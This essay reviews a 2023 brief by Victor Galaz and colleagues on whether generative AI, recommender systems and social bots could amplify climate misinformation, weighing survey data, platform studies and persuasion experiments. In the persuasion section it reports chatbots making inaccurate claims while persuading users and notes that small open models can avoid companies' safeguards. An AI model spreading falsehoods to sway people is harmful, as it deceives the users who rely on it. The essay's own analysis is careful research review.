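# Victor Galaz on generative AI and the risk of climate misinformation

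## The 2023 brief and its argument

In *AI could create a perfect storm of climate misinformation*, Victor Galaz, Hannah Metzler and colleagues warn that false claims about climate change may spread faster and convince more people. They attribute this danger to the combination of AI that writes text and makes pictures on request, software that chooses what people see on social media, and automated accounts that post there. The brief came out in May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.

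### Authors, occasion and versions

Galaz is an associate professor of political science at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a sustainability research centre at Stockholm University. He also directs a programme on governance, technology and complexity at the Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics, which belongs to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. According to his Stockholm Resilience Centre profile, *Victor Galaz*, he helped lead the centre until 2023, in later years as deputy director, and has worked on subjects including geoengineering, finance and early warning of epidemics. He has five co-authors. Stefan Daume also works at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, and Arvid Marklund is at the Beijer Institute. Metzler has posts at the Medical University of Vienna and the Complexity Science Hub Vienna. Andreas Olsson and Björn Lindström are at the Department of Clinical Neurosciences of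 the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm.

The six wrote the brief as an "independent contribution" to the Nobel Prize Summit *Truth, Trust and Hope*, a meeting on misinformation and trust in science held in Washington from 24 to 26 May 2023 in partnership with the US National Academy of Sciences. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2023) dates the presentation to 25 May. The PDF's version date is 16 June. Galaz and colleagues posted the brief on the preprint server arXiv on 22 June and a revision four days later.

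The 2023 brief by Galaz and colleagues has two titles, so it can look like two publications. The cover uses "AI could create a perfect storm of climate misinformation", while the suggested citation inside and the centre's web edition use *Climate misinformation in a climate of misinformation*. A page on the centre's site dated October 2024 is a later listing of the same brief.

The brief is a short synthesis, 26 pages with references, of existing research, including some of the authors' own. It contains no new experiments or data. Most chapters are signed, and their tone varies by author. Metzler, writing on emotion, stresses that people do not believe everything that upsets them. Galaz, Daume and Marklund, writing on generative AI, are much more alarmed. The brief gives no probability, size or date for the storm it warns of, so nobody can score the warning as a forecast, but readers can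 check each part of the argument.

### Terms

Galaz and colleagues define misinformation as unintentionally inaccurate information, and disinformation as deliberately false or misleading information. They admit that the line is hard to draw in practice. The distinction depends on the speaker's intent, which the wording doesn't reveal. A lobbyist who invents a statistic produces disinformation, but a retired engineer who believes it and repeats it word for word spreads misinformation. In much of the brief, they use "misinformation" loosely for both.

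A second distinction, between planned and unplanned falsehoods, matters more to the argument. Fossil fuel companies have tried to sway public opinion on climate, and vested interests have paid for lobbying and for think tanks that deny climate change. In these cases, Galaz writes, there is an intent, a plan and somebody in charge. Other falsehoods spread with nobody directing them, as users, platform software and online networks react to one another. Galaz adds that the two often mix. The difference matters for remedies because an investigator can trace a planned campaign to whoever paid for it, whereas unplanned spread leaves little to act on except the platform's design and the users' habits.

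Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. A large language model is a type of generative AI that learns from huge amounts of text to write and converse. One example is GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT when the brief appeared. A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or accounts a user sees. Platforms generally tune it to increase engagement, such as likes, shares and comments. Amplification is anything that brings a post to more people than it would otherwise have reached. Targeting means fitting a message to the views or traits of a particular group or person.

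A social bot is an automated account that posts and interacts with others. Social bots can be benign. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Key terms* page lists news aggregation and user assistance among their uses, along with spam and influence campaigns. Outsiders can study this activity only with researcher data access, which means that independent researchers can obtain a platform's data. They often get it through an API, an interface that programs use to request data.

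### The chain of argument

The authors never set their case out as a numbered argument, but it has four steps.

1. Generative AI makes false content cheap and convincing. The authors discuss this under the headings of accessibility, sophistication and persuasion, and they cite tests of language models and experiments with human readers.
2. Recommender systems and social bots spread the content. Here the authors offer four simplified models of how a post travels, together with studies of real platforms, among them their own work on a pro-meat campaign under the hashtag #yes2meat. The main cases date from between 2010 and 2020, so they come from before ChatGPT.
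3. People believe part of what they see. Olsson and Lindström cite a finding that people rate a statement as truer the more likes it has. They also concede that science knows much less about false beliefs picked up online than about belief in general.
4. Collective action on climate suffers. Slowing climate change takes cooperation across the world over a very long time, and Galaz reasons that polarisation, distrust of science and false information could undermine it. He supports this with opinion surveys, with research on vaccine misinformation and with cases of opposition to wind farms.

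Each step has some research behind it, but the connections between the steps are inferred. The authors cite no study that traces an AI-written climate falsehood from the model through a feed to its effect on someone's beliefs, let alone on their support for a policy. They come close to acknowledging this when they write that it is "too early to assess" how far generative AI will allow persuasion at scale.

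How the steps connect matters because their effects multiply. If AI makes false articles a hundred times cheaper but recommender systems show them to nobody, or readers dismiss them, the effect on climate policy stays near zero. Modest gains at every step could also compound into a large one. We can therefore infer little about the overall effect from evidence that one step is strong.

### What surveys show about climate beliefs

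For the last step, Galaz relies on two pieces of survey research. One is *The Impacts of Climate Disinformation on Public Perception* (2022), by Climate Action Against Disinformation, a coalition of about 50 campaigning organisations. The coalition commissioned the survey with the Conscious Advertising Network, and YouGov put a long list of true and false statements to nearly 10,000 adults in Australia, Brazil, Germany, India, the UK and the US in October 2022. In the US and Australia, 33% accepted the statement that warming is natural and not a direct result of human activity. In Brazil, 24% thought the temperature record was unreliable or rigged, and in the UK, 29% thought that a significant number of scientists disagree about the cause of climate change.

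These figures need some care because the respondents came from opt-in online panels, and the Indian sample leaned towards city dwellers and the better educated. The wording of the statements matters more than the sampling. The one that drew 33% agreement opens with the true remark that the climate has always changed, and respondents had to accept or reject the whole sentence. When asked separately, 46% of the same American sample doubted that human activity is the main cause of climate change. The coalition also reports that between 55% and 85% of people in each country believe at least one false statement about climate change, but its list of false statements includes policy opinions, such as the view that countries should focus on carbon capture rather than cutting emissions.

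In more recent American polls, fewer people attribute warming to natural causes. Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Change in the American Mind*, found that 27% attribute it mostly to natural changes and 59% mostly to people. Pew Research Center (2026) found 22% and 48%. Because the questions differ, these numbers can't be compared with the 33% to show a trend.

The report by the coalition Climate Action Against Disinformation offers a clue about what causes the false beliefs, but it does not fit easily with the brief. The coalition compared people's answers with their media habits and found little overall difference between those who use social media and those who do not, although users in India often did worse. In the UK, people who relied mainly on social media for information were the most likely to get top marks. The differences were starker for older media. Among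 regular Fox News viewers, 59% thought that scientists disagree about the cause of climate change, compared with 36% of Americans generally.

Even that contrast proves little, because people who already doubt climate science may prefer Fox News. The scoring also counted "don't know" as not believing a falsehood, so someone who knew nothing about the subject could score very well, and people who followed the news closely had more chances to be wrong. YouGov finished its interviews a month before ChatGPT appeared, so the survey cannot show any effect of generative AI.

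Galaz's other source, *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022), concerns a different kind of error. In spring 2021, the researchers asked 6,119 Americans to guess how many of their fellow Americans worry about climate change and support particular policies. They then compared the average guess with national polls.

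| Opinion | Americans who hold it (%) | Average guess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66 | 43.3 |
| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, offset by other tax cuts | 67 | 36.6 |
| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80 | 43.4 |
| Support fully renewable electricity by 2035 | 66 | 39.5 |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66 | 37.9 |

Psychologists call this kind of shared mistake pluralistic ignorance. It could hold back action even if no one is wrong about the climate itself, because people who think they are outnumbered tend to keep quiet.

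In the brief, Galaz attributes the gap partly to biased and incorrect media reporting. Sparkman and colleagues are more careful, calling their evidence on causes preliminary and correlational and advising against assuming a media effect until experiments confirm one. Consumers of conservative news misjudged the public by more, but the audiences of every type of outlet were off by around 25 to 30 points, so the choice of outlet can explain only a small part of the error. The researchers asked about newspapers, radio, television and news sites, but did not measure exposure to recommender systems or bots.

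Experiments can test cause more directly, and they suggest that beliefs and action are loosely connected. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, found the same kind of underestimation in 11 countries. They then told some participants the true level of agreement. Among people who accept that climate change is real, the correction barely raised their willingness to voice their opinion and did not noticeably change the other outcomes, such as willingness to change their lifestyle. In another experiment, *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, news articles made American climate sceptics take the problem more seriously but did not change their support for climate policies. Both experiments used accurate information, and falsehoods might work differently. According to *Not that different after all*,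 people who believe climate conspiracy theories are less willing to support climate policy. Most of the evidence for that link is correlational, though at least one experiment with a conspiracy video points to a causal effect.

Pew Research Center has asked Americans about the cause of warming since 2016, and the share who name human activity has stayed between 45% and 53%, including in the years since ChatGPT's release. If generative AI had a large net effect on this belief, it would probably have shown up by now. The polls could miss a small effect, or one that other influences cancelled out, and the question does not cover false claims about wind farms or electric cars. Low exposure may be part of the explanation, since only 24% of Americans told Leiserowitz and colleagues that they come across global warming on social media at least once a month.

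### How firmly the authors put it

The brief's wording shifts between caution and alarm. The title uses "could". In the introduction, the authors write that the mix of technologies "may very well result in a perfect storm of misinformation", and in the next sentence that "The time to act on these risks is now." Galaz writes that false information "could undermine" collective action, but also that misinformation "is taking its toll on public opinion", a stronger claim than his two surveys support. The chapter on generative AI refers to "tremendous risks" and at the end calls it "naive" to assume that climate action will be unaffected.

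The authors generally hedge their claims about consequences but describe the technology without qualification. This is a defensible way to write about a tool that was six months old, but a reader who remembers only the strong phrases will mistake their conjecture for a finding. Galaz has since made a firmer claim. When the Beijer Institute (2025) announced his book *Dark Machines*, he said that generative AI "is contributing to the increased diffusion of false climate information".

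## What studies of social media show about the spread of false climate claims

In the second step of the brief's argument, Galaz and colleagues describe four ways a post with false content can spread: through a network of followers, by algorithm, by emotion and by automation. They adapted these models from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and call them highly simplified.

### One post, four ways to spread

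Suppose a man with 200 followers posts that his local wind farm uses more electricity than it produces. The claim is false, but he believes it. This example and the numbers that follow are invented to show how the models differ.

In the network model, the post spreads only when people share it with their own followers. If 1 viewer in 400 shares it and everyone has 200 followers, the first 200 viewers produce half a share on average, which brings in 100 new viewers, who bring in 50, and so on. The post stops spreading after reaching about 400 people.

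In the algorithmic model, a recommender system also shows the post to strangers who have engaged with similar material, such as complaints about electricity bills. If the system adds 100 strangers to the audience of the original post and of each share, each round of viewers is three-quarters the size of the one before, and the post now reaches about 1,200 people in total.

Then the man rewrites the post to say that the wind company is lying and pensioners will freeze. This is the emotional model, in which angry readers share more and the recommender system promotes posts that get a strong reaction. If the anger only doubles the sharing rate to 1 in 200, each round of sharing is one and a half times as big as the last, and the post keeps spreading until there are no more interested people to reach.

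In the automated model, somebody also has 50 social bots share the angry version. The post then spreads from 51 accounts instead of one, and if the recommender system counts the bots' activity as human interest, it shows the post to even more strangers.

Spread has a tipping point, so a small rise in the sharing rate matters a great deal for a post close to that point and hardly at all for one far below it. None of the four models includes generative AI, but it could affect whether a post reaches the tipping point. Galaz and colleagues point out that online platforms make it easy to test two versions of a message against each other, and generative AI can produce new versions at almost no cost. A campaigner who tries a hundred wordings needs only one that spreads widely. But rival campaigners can do the same, and they all compete for the same readers' time.

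### The Facebook voting experiment

Galaz and colleagues cite an experiment from the day of the 2010 US congressional elections to show that platform design can change behaviour. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly divided the adult Americans who opened Facebook that day into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their news feed that urged them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

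The brief mistakenly states that users who saw that a close friend had voted were 2.08% more likely to vote themselves. In the original paper, 2.08 percentage points is the difference in clicks on the button. Of the people who saw their friends' faces, 20.04% clicked it, compared with 17.96% of those who saw only the message. Some people may click to look good in front of their friends. To find out who voted, the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the faces than among people who saw nothing, less than a fifth of the figure in the brief. The message without faces had no measurable effect on turnout.

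The brief's general point still holds after the correction, because even the smaller effect amounts to many votes. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends, together 0.14% of the voting-age population. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found higher turnout.

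The effect spread only between close friends, though, which complicates the brief's argument. The researchers identified close friendships by how often people interacted on the site, and these made up 7% of all friendships. They found no evidence that other Facebook friends affected turnout, and they suspect that some of the persuading happened face to face. If false beliefs spread like voting, a bot or a stranger in someone's feed would have little influence. But false beliefs may spread differently, because voting is a respectable act that takes an hour, and many of these users probably intended to do it anyway.

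### Algorithms, anger and belief

There is less evidence for the algorithmic model. Galaz and colleagues cite research showing that suggestions about whom to follow shape people's networks, and that content recommendations can reinforce users' preference for views like their own. But their closing chapter says researchers still need to find out how optimising for engagement affects the spread of climate misinformation. This is a large gap in a central part of the argument, and outsiders can rarely fill it because they cannot see what the software showed to whom.

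More is known about emotion, the subject of Metzler's chapter. Posts that provoke strong feelings get more engagement, and hostile moral language about a disliked group seems particularly effective at attracting it. People with extreme views are also keener to persuade others. They become highly visible, while the moderate majority mostly stays silent and so looks smaller than it is. This could be one reason why Americans underestimate each other's support for climate policy.

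Metzler adds the qualification that, before believing an upsetting claim, people consider who is sharing it, whether they trust the source and whether it fits what they already know. Someone may react angrily to a false story because they recognise it as false. The chapters on technology would have benefited from this qualification.

If an engineer at the wind farm writes a furious reply to the invented post and forty of her colleagues join in, the recommender system registers 41 comments and shows the post to more people, although none of the 41 believed it. Engagement is therefore a poor measure of belief. The replies could still do harm, because the larger audience they attract may include people who know nothing about wind farms.

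### Bots in the Australian bushfires

The brief's main evidence for the automated model is *Automated framing of climate change* by Daume, Galaz and Bjersér (2023), two of whom also co-wrote the brief. They analysed more than a million tweets about the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020 to work out how the tweets framed climate change and how far bots amplified each framing. Bots spread messages both supporting and opposing climate action, and they gave more of a boost to appeals to emotions such as sympathy or humour.

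Galaz and colleagues report this much but leave out that climate denial made up only a small share of the conversation and received limited amplification. That result surely matters most for a warning about misinformation.

Daume and colleagues also found that tweets about bots spreading climate denial were amplified more than the climate-critical messages that bots were spreading. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires* (2022) describes one such story, a news article about research indicating that bots and trolls were boosting #ArsonEmergency, a hashtag that people used to blame the fires on arsonists. Such reports, even when accurate, can lead readers to overestimate what bots achieve.

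Other studies have found that bots play a bigger role, including one in the journal *Climate Policy* that Scientific American described in *Twitter Bots Are a Major Source of Climate Disinformation*. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024), a study of tweets about climate movements, found the mixed result summarized in its title. Daume, Bjersér and Galaz (2023) reviewed the research in *Mapping the automation of Twitter communications on climate change* and found that it lacks common methods for measuring the impact of bots, which contributes to "simplistic causal claims" about their effect on public opinion.

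Bot activity is likely to get harder to measure. Some detection tools look for the same message posted repeatedly, and a language model can reword each copy. A future study could therefore find fewer bots only because its tools missed more of them.

### The campaign against the planetary health diet

The brief's most detailed case is about food. In January 2019 the EAT-Lancet Commission, 37 scientists brought together by the EAT Foundation and the medical journal *The Lancet*, published a "planetary health diet". The commission recommended that people worldwide eat less than half as much red meat and sugar, and twice as much fruit, vegetables, pulses and nuts. Critics of the diet used the hashtag #yes2meat on Twitter.

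Garcia, Galaz and Daume (2019), in *EAT-Lancet vs. #yes2meat*, traced the start of the countermovement to about a week before the launch. The main numbers come from the Complexity Science Hub Vienna's press release for the study, *Planetary health diet under attack by pro-meat movement* (2019). The researchers analysed 8.5 million tweets by 4,278 users and grouped the users by whom they followed. The critics reached 26 million people and the scientists and other supporters 25 million, although the critics had only 1.3 million followers to the supporters' 3.45 million. Bots did not drive the backlash, and users whom the researchers had classed as undecided retweeted critics six times as often as they retweeted supporters.

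The press release says that the campaign "may have helped sway" undecided users, but the brief goes further and says that it "successfully swayed" them. The retweets can't show whether it did, because people who looked undecided in January may already have leaned towards the critics, and the researchers did not ask anyone what they believed. Galaz and colleagues also suggest that the platform's own amplification probably explains how the critics reached so many people with so few followers. That is plausible, but energetic sharing by committed users could produce the same pattern.

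The researchers were not entirely neutral, either. Quartz's *How social media scrambled the rollout of the EAT-Lancet report* notes that Galaz's centre is a scientific partner of the EAT Foundation, although the researchers say EAT did not fund the study.

Later investigations fit the finding about bots and give more detail about the people involved. Changing Markets' *Meat vs EAT-Lancet* (2025), a report by a campaigning foundation, examined critical tweets from June 2018 to April 2019. A hundred accounts, none of which appeared to be bots, wrote nearly half of the tweets and drew more than 90% of the engagement. The most influential were doctors, health influencers, authors and scientists. Thirty-three of the hundred seemed to form a coordinated network. They tagged one another and used similar or identical wording, and more than 60% of the links they shared led to articles by members of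 the network.

Like-minded people often behave this way without a plan, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that anyone organized it. But *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the climate news site DeSmog, describes a leaked document that ties the backlash to the public relations firm Red Flag, which appears to have worked for the Animal Agriculture Alliance, a coalition of meat and dairy companies. Red Flag did not reply to a request for comment before publication, according to DW's *Online attacks threaten major climate-friendly diet report* (2025).

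The campaign may have had a political effect. In March 2019, the World Health Organization withdrew its sponsorship of an event promoting the diet after pressure from Italy. Changing Markets notes that the Italian objections echoed arguments from Twitter. But Italy has a food industry and a cuisine it is proud of, so its diplomats might well have objected without the campaign.

The campaign in the brief's best example needed neither bots nor generative AI. Galaz and colleagues treat it as a baseline, reasoning that if people could do this by hand in 2019, AI could amplify the next campaign in new ways. The evidence on who got the engagement suggests less cause for alarm. The campaign had no shortage of text, and its strength came from a few dozen people whose followers trusted them on health. A language model can't readily supply that trust, though it might save such people some writing time.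 AI could make more difference where a campaign lacks committed supporters. In a dispute over a single wind farm, for example, a few dozen invented neighbours might pass for a local movement.

The commission's updated report, published on 3 October 2025, provided a chance to compare the reaction with that of 2019. #Yes2Meat was used fairly little before the launch, with Changing Markets counting just over 2,000 uses between June 2024 and May 2025, or about six a day. On launch day, DW reported that a Changing Markets campaigner saw signs of renewed resistance. Earlier that week, the commission's co-chair Johan Rockström had told reporters that the new report was ready to "meet that assault". The advocacy site FoodPrint wrote in *The meat industry smeared the Planetary Health Diet* that the hashtag was "once again picking up steam". None of these sources gives figures for the reaction after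 the launch, so they can't show whether it was bigger than in 2019 or whether AI played any part.

### AI-made content in circulation

When the brief came out, there was little AI-made misinformation for it to cite. It cites a count by NewsGuard, an organisation that rates news websites, which in April 2023 identified 49 sites in seven languages that looked like ordinary news outlets but seemed to consist of AI-generated text. The count included AI-written news sites of any kind, so it shows that people had begun to use the technology for cheap publishing, but not that they were using it to spread false climate claims.

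DeSmog's *AI 'Slop' Websites Are Publishing Climate Science Denial* investigates Climate Cosmos, a website that published several stories a day with a handful of listed contributors. In June 2025 the news aggregator MSN, which has around 200 million visitors a month, carried its article "Why Top Experts Are Rethinking Climate Alarmism". The article cited a survey by the Global Climate Research Institute, but neither the institute nor the named author exists. Another article on the site opened with what looked like a chatbot's offer to help write the piece and search for the latest information.

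This case does connect the first two steps of the brief's argument. Someone apparently used AI to produce false climate content cheaply for Climate Cosmos, and MSN, where the site had more than 45,000 subscribers, distributed it. The Heartland Institute and the blog Watts Up With That, which both reject mainstream climate science, cited the site, and CFACT, another such group, reprinted one of its articles.

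Philip Newell of Climate Action Against Disinformation, the coalition whose survey Galaz used, told DeSmog that the site seemed to be mostly "AI slop" meant to attract clicks. It doesn't look like a propaganda campaign, since many of its articles supported climate action and one of its videos listed the ten snowiest cities in Hawaii. The site's director said that he had no interest in publishing misinformation, that the articles in question were offline and that he was tightening checks. In July all of the publisher's material disappeared from MSN, which shows that a site that can produce articles cheaply still depends on a distributor and can lose it suddenly.

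The coalition's own figures before COP30, the UN climate summit in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, sound much more dramatic. AFP's *AI-generated disinformation tactics spotted ahead of COP30* (2025) reports that the coalition and the Observatory for Information Integrity found that disinformation related to the summit surged by 267%, "or more than 14,000 examples", between July and September. The figure covers disinformation about COP in general, not only AI fakes. One of AFP's examples is an AI-generated video of a nonexistent reporter in an invented scene of a flooded Belém. Two others are real videos falsely presented as footage of Belém, one from Tbilisi and the other two years old.

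The size of the increase is also unclear. The earlier figure was about 3,800 if 14,000 is the total after a 267% rise, or about 5,200 if 14,000 counts only the additional examples. AFP does not give the starting period, explain how the researchers identified an example or say how many involved AI. People talk more about a summit as it approaches, so true posts about COP30 probably increased over the same months too. To show that the conversation was becoming less accurate, the researchers would need to measure what share of all posts about the summit were false.

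Even a perfect count of false posts is a poor guide to how many people saw them, since a video that millions watch adds only one to the total. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Pro-meat misinformation rife on social media, says report* (2023) covers a study that found almost a million misleading posts about meat, dairy and alternative diets in 14 months. The posts drew 3.6 million likes, shares and comments, and just 50 accounts got half of those. Posts from the other 400,000 or so accounts therefore averaged roughly two reactions each. If AI had doubled the number of posts in this second group, and the new ones had drawn as few reactions as the old, the total number of posts would have nearly doubled but total reactions would have risen by only about half.

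Views would be a better measure, but someone who watches the video of a flooded Belém may laugh at it, forget it or already think the city is a poor choice for a summit. To learn whether the video changed minds, researchers would have to withhold it from a random group of users and compare them with the rest, as Bond and colleagues did with the voting message. They would need TikTok's help.

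## What experiments show about AI-written climate falsehoods

The persuasiveness of misinformation is easier to study than its spread, because researchers can run persuasion experiments without a platform's help. Galaz and colleagues had few such experiments to draw on in 2023.

### Accessibility, sophistication and persuasion

Galaz, Daume and Marklund make three claims about generative AI in the brief's chapter *A game changer for misinformation*, under the headings of accessibility, sophistication and persuasion.

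Generative AI lets people with little skill or money produce realistic false content. Galaz and his coauthors gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a one-sentence request, and within seconds it wrote a short post playing down the Australian bushfires. Someone who adds examples of successful posts can get the same message in the style of a particular political group. A company can monitor how people use a model on its own servers, but that monitoring doesn't cover the small models that volunteers had already built to run on a laptop.

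Sophistication refers to the quality and variety of the text. Galaz and his co-authors acknowledge that posting the same slogan repeatedly doesn't require AI, and that social media users often see through crude tactics. But a language model can also write long, authoritative-sounding articles and reword them endlessly, which helps a few people appear to be many and evade bot detection. The authors suggest it could be used to flood platforms with varied versions of a false rumour that climate scientists had manipulated data for a UN report.

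Galaz and his colleagues write that a falsehood has tangible effects only if it persuades someone, which is harder than spreading it. They expect chatbots to make persuasion easier by adapting to each user in real time. Their example of a persuasive system is Cicero, which Meta built to negotiate with human players in the board game Diplomacy, a very different task from changing someone's mind about a carbon tax.

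Parts of the chapter dated quickly. It described sophisticated tools for synthetic video and voice as not yet public, but by 2025 people were sharing AI-generated videos such as the one of a flooded Belém. It also listed GPT-4 as available to programmers only through a waiting list. However, later experiments confirm its point about small models.

### The experiments the brief cites

Ben Buchanan and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few real headlines from *The Epoch Times*, which the brief calls disreputable, and it wrote new ones in the same style. They also used it to write slanted news stories and messages meant to deepen social divisions. These tests show what a model can write, but readers may still not believe it.

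Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that readers took first-person pronouns, contractions and talk of family as signs that a person rather than a machine had written a text. Because a model can easily produce all three, it can write text that seems more human than what people write.

The brief's sources disagree on whether such text changes opinions. Sarah Kreps and colleagues (2022) found that people largely couldn't tell AI text from human text, but found no evidence that the AI text changed their policy views. Hui Bai and colleagues, whose work was a preprint in 2023, found AI messages about as persuasive as human ones.

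*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), the published version, covers three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. Some read an argument by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and a control group read something irrelevant, such as a history of skiing. In two of the experiments, others read an argument by an ordinary person. The AI messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points, and the human ones by 3.4. For a ban on assault weapons, the figures were 1.8 and 2.4. Neither difference between AI and human messages was statistically significant.

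The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Kreps and colleagues tested fabricated news stories from GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, while Bai's experiments tested messages that argued openly for a policy. People can believe a news story without concluding anything about what the government should do. The human writers in Bai's experiments were also not professional campaigners, so matching them is a modest achievement.

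One of the policies was a carbon tax, and the AI messages argued for it. This early work therefore provides some evidence that AI can win support for climate policy, but no evidence that it can spread climate denial.

### From messages to conversations

In a later study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to take and compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group. A chat with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the chat's effect remained a month later.

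A second team, led by Hause Lin, tested chatbots that campaigned for candidates in national elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report a shift of 2 to 3 points out of 100 in the US presidential race, about a third of which remained after a month. They estimate that political advertising typically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a much larger shift in Canada and Poland, where fewer people may have made up their minds.

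| Experiment | What participants did | Participants | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Read a short message about a policy | 4,829 Americans | About 2 to 4 |
| Lin and colleagues, US | Chatted about a presidential candidate | 2,306 Americans | About 2 to 3 |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | Chatted about a candidate they opposed | 3,648 Canadians and Poles | About 10 |
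| Hackenburg and colleagues, average setting | Chatted about a political issue | 76,977 Britons in the whole study | 9.4 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, most persuasive settings | Chatted about a political issue | Estimate from the same study | 15.9 |

The British chats were persuasive because of the amount of information in them. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

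Overall, 81% of those claims passed an automated accuracy check. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to argue with facts and 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. David Rand, who worked on both projects, told Science News that if a model has to produce enough facts, it eventually runs out of good ones.

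For the brief, it matters a great deal whether the false claims did the persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues think they were more likely a by-product. Instructing one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The analysis across all their conditions is better evidence. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion. On that evidence, a campaigner gains nothing by lying when true facts will do, but someone who wants to deny that people are warming the planet has few true facts to use.

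The study also supports the brief's point about accessibility. The researchers raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9 by training a second model to pick the most promising of a dozen or more possible replies. That made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a campaign would not need a leading company's model or have to get past its safeguards.

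These experiments do not directly test the case that worries Galaz. Climate and environment was only one of 15 main subject areas in the British study, and the headline figures combine all 15. Moving someone from 50 to 59 on a policy is also different from convincing them that the temperature record is fake.

### What targeting adds

Galaz and colleagues expect AI to tailor falsehoods to people's demographics and politics. Later experiments support this part of their case least. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained the models on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and never more than 1. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic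 one.

Some evidence points the other way. Participants in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* rated AI messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology. They were also willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used such messages. But the ratings measure how convincing people find a message, and people can rate an argument highly without changing their minds.

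Campaigners can target people by choosing whom to contact and about what, as well as by tailoring the message to the reader. Someone who contacts the 3,000 households near a planned wind farm the week before the council votes reaches people whose opinions count and may not be settled. The experiments can't measure the advantage of choosing an audience this way because they assign participants to messages at random.

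### Likes and false beliefs

Most people in these experiments read or chatted alone, whereas social media users also see what others think of a post. In their chapter of the brief by Galaz and colleagues, the neuroscientists Olsson and Lindström describe likes, comments and shares as social rewards. Approval engages the same dopamine-based learning system in the brain as other rewards, so people come to seek out information that their own group likes.

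If 30 neighbours like a man's false post about the local wind farm, he has a reason to write another. The likes will also make the claim seem somewhat truer to the next reader, if the finding that Olsson and Lindström cite holds here. People may also care more about belonging to a group than about being right. Olsson and Lindström add that reasoning that looks politically biased can be a rational inference from what someone already believes.

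Their explanation suggests that fake neighbours could influence a local dispute even with weak arguments, because their likes alone might make a claim seem truer. The persuasion experiments did not test this, so it remains a conjecture.

### Demand and attention

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), a few months after the brief, that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They argue that false content was already abundant and cheap, and that most people see little of it because only a small minority seeks it out. The brief cites earlier work by two of these critics. Metzler cites Mercier in her chapter on emotion, and the closing chapter cites Altay to support the view that misinformation is largely a symptom of deeper problems, such as polarisation and distrust of institutions.

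The objection to the accessibility argument is strong. Most misleading posts about meat already drew almost no reaction, and making such posts easier to write would mostly add more that few people react to. The exception is where false content is scarce, such as in a local planning dispute or in a language in which few campaigners write.

Making falsehoods more sophisticated probably adds little to their effect. In Bai's experiment on gun control, 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it, yet the AI messages were no more persuasive than those written by ordinary people. Crude fakes can also spread widely, as in the brief's example of a badly made 2018 video of Donald Trump telling Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. Better fakes would have more effect where they help bots escape detection, because convincing bots can make a falsehood seem more popular than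 it is.

Hackenburg and colleagues name attention as perhaps the most important limit on their persuasion results, since it is unclear whether people would sit through long, fact-filled political arguments outside a survey. Their participants stayed for nine minutes on average, even though they could have left after two exchanges and still been paid, but they had signed up for a study. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that Lin's participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. A campaigner first has to find people who will start such a conversation.

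The objection is much weaker when people start the conversation themselves, because someone who asks a chatbot whether wind turbines are worth building already wants an answer and is paying attention.

### People who merely ask

Galaz and colleagues mostly consider people who use AI to deceive others, and say little about chatbots that mislead their own users without anyone intending it. UNESCO and University College London studied this possibility and presented their report at the COP31 summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. They tested up to 33 models on nine sets of climate and environmental data and on 656 questions about climate policy.

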